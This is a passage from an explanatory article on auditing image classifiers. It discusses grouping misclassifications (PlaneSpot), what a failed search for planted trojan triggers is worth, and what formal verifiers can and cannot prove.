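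This takes only one run of the network per image, plus the grouping. Such methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows all the blindspots of a real classifier. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained networks to detect squares in synthetic pictures and mislabelled pictures with chosen combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate on other pictures and almost always wrong on the chosen ones. In 100 such set-ups, PlaneSpot matched and often outperformed earlier methods, and experiments with real photographs showed similar trends.

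A group can still give the wrong impression. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%, and an examiner would conclude that the classifier always fails when people are present. To avoid this, the examiner has to find more photographs of zebras with people, including ones the classifier gets right.

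Common failures also rank higher than rare ones. A group of 50 images with 40 errors gets a value of 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a group of five images, all misclassified, gets 1 × 5 = 5. Rare failures may not form a group at all. If a trigger appears in one of every 3,000 images, it takes about 60,000 labelled images to collect 20 examples, and PlaneSpot would split those examples by their correct class. The four-pixel classifier makes no mistakes on its test images, so there would be no failures to group.

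### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Booth and colleagues warn that a lack of bad samples does not show that a system has no defects, and that users might come to trust the system too much. An examiner who searches and finds nothing may therefore seem no better off than one whose saliency maps reveal no problems.

But the value of an empty result depends on how likely the method was to find the fault if there was one. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a network contains a trigger like those in the trojan benchmark. People who saw the output of all the synthesis tools recognised roughly 40% of those triggers. If they recognise nothing this time, and the tools never cause false alarms, the probability of a trigger falls to

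(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 13%.

If the trigger does not change the maps of ordinary images, finding nothing suspicious in those maps leaves the probability at 20%. The search is therefore better evidence than the maps, but it is still not strong. The 40% figure also comes from planted triggers with a known target label, and nobody has a comparable figure for unfamiliar natural faults.

A verifier can prove that the four-pixel classifier gives a negative label to every image in which x₁ is at most x₂ and x₄ is at most 0.9. The proof rules out even rare exceptions, so it does not depend on a detection rate. If the examiner drops the condition on x₄, the proof fails and the verifier can return a counterexample such as (0, 1, 0, 1). If the verifier runs out of time, the examiner does not learn whether the statement is true.

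A proof can be wrong if the software that produces it has errors. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and it included some networks designed to test the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input extremely close to a decision boundary may not get the label that the proof implies.

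The examiner also has to state precisely what to prove. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a dog, so verifiers usually prove that the label stays the same in a small region around a known photograph. Such a proof can be correct even when the label is wrong for some images in that region, as with the digit network that provably kept its label while people saw the digit change.
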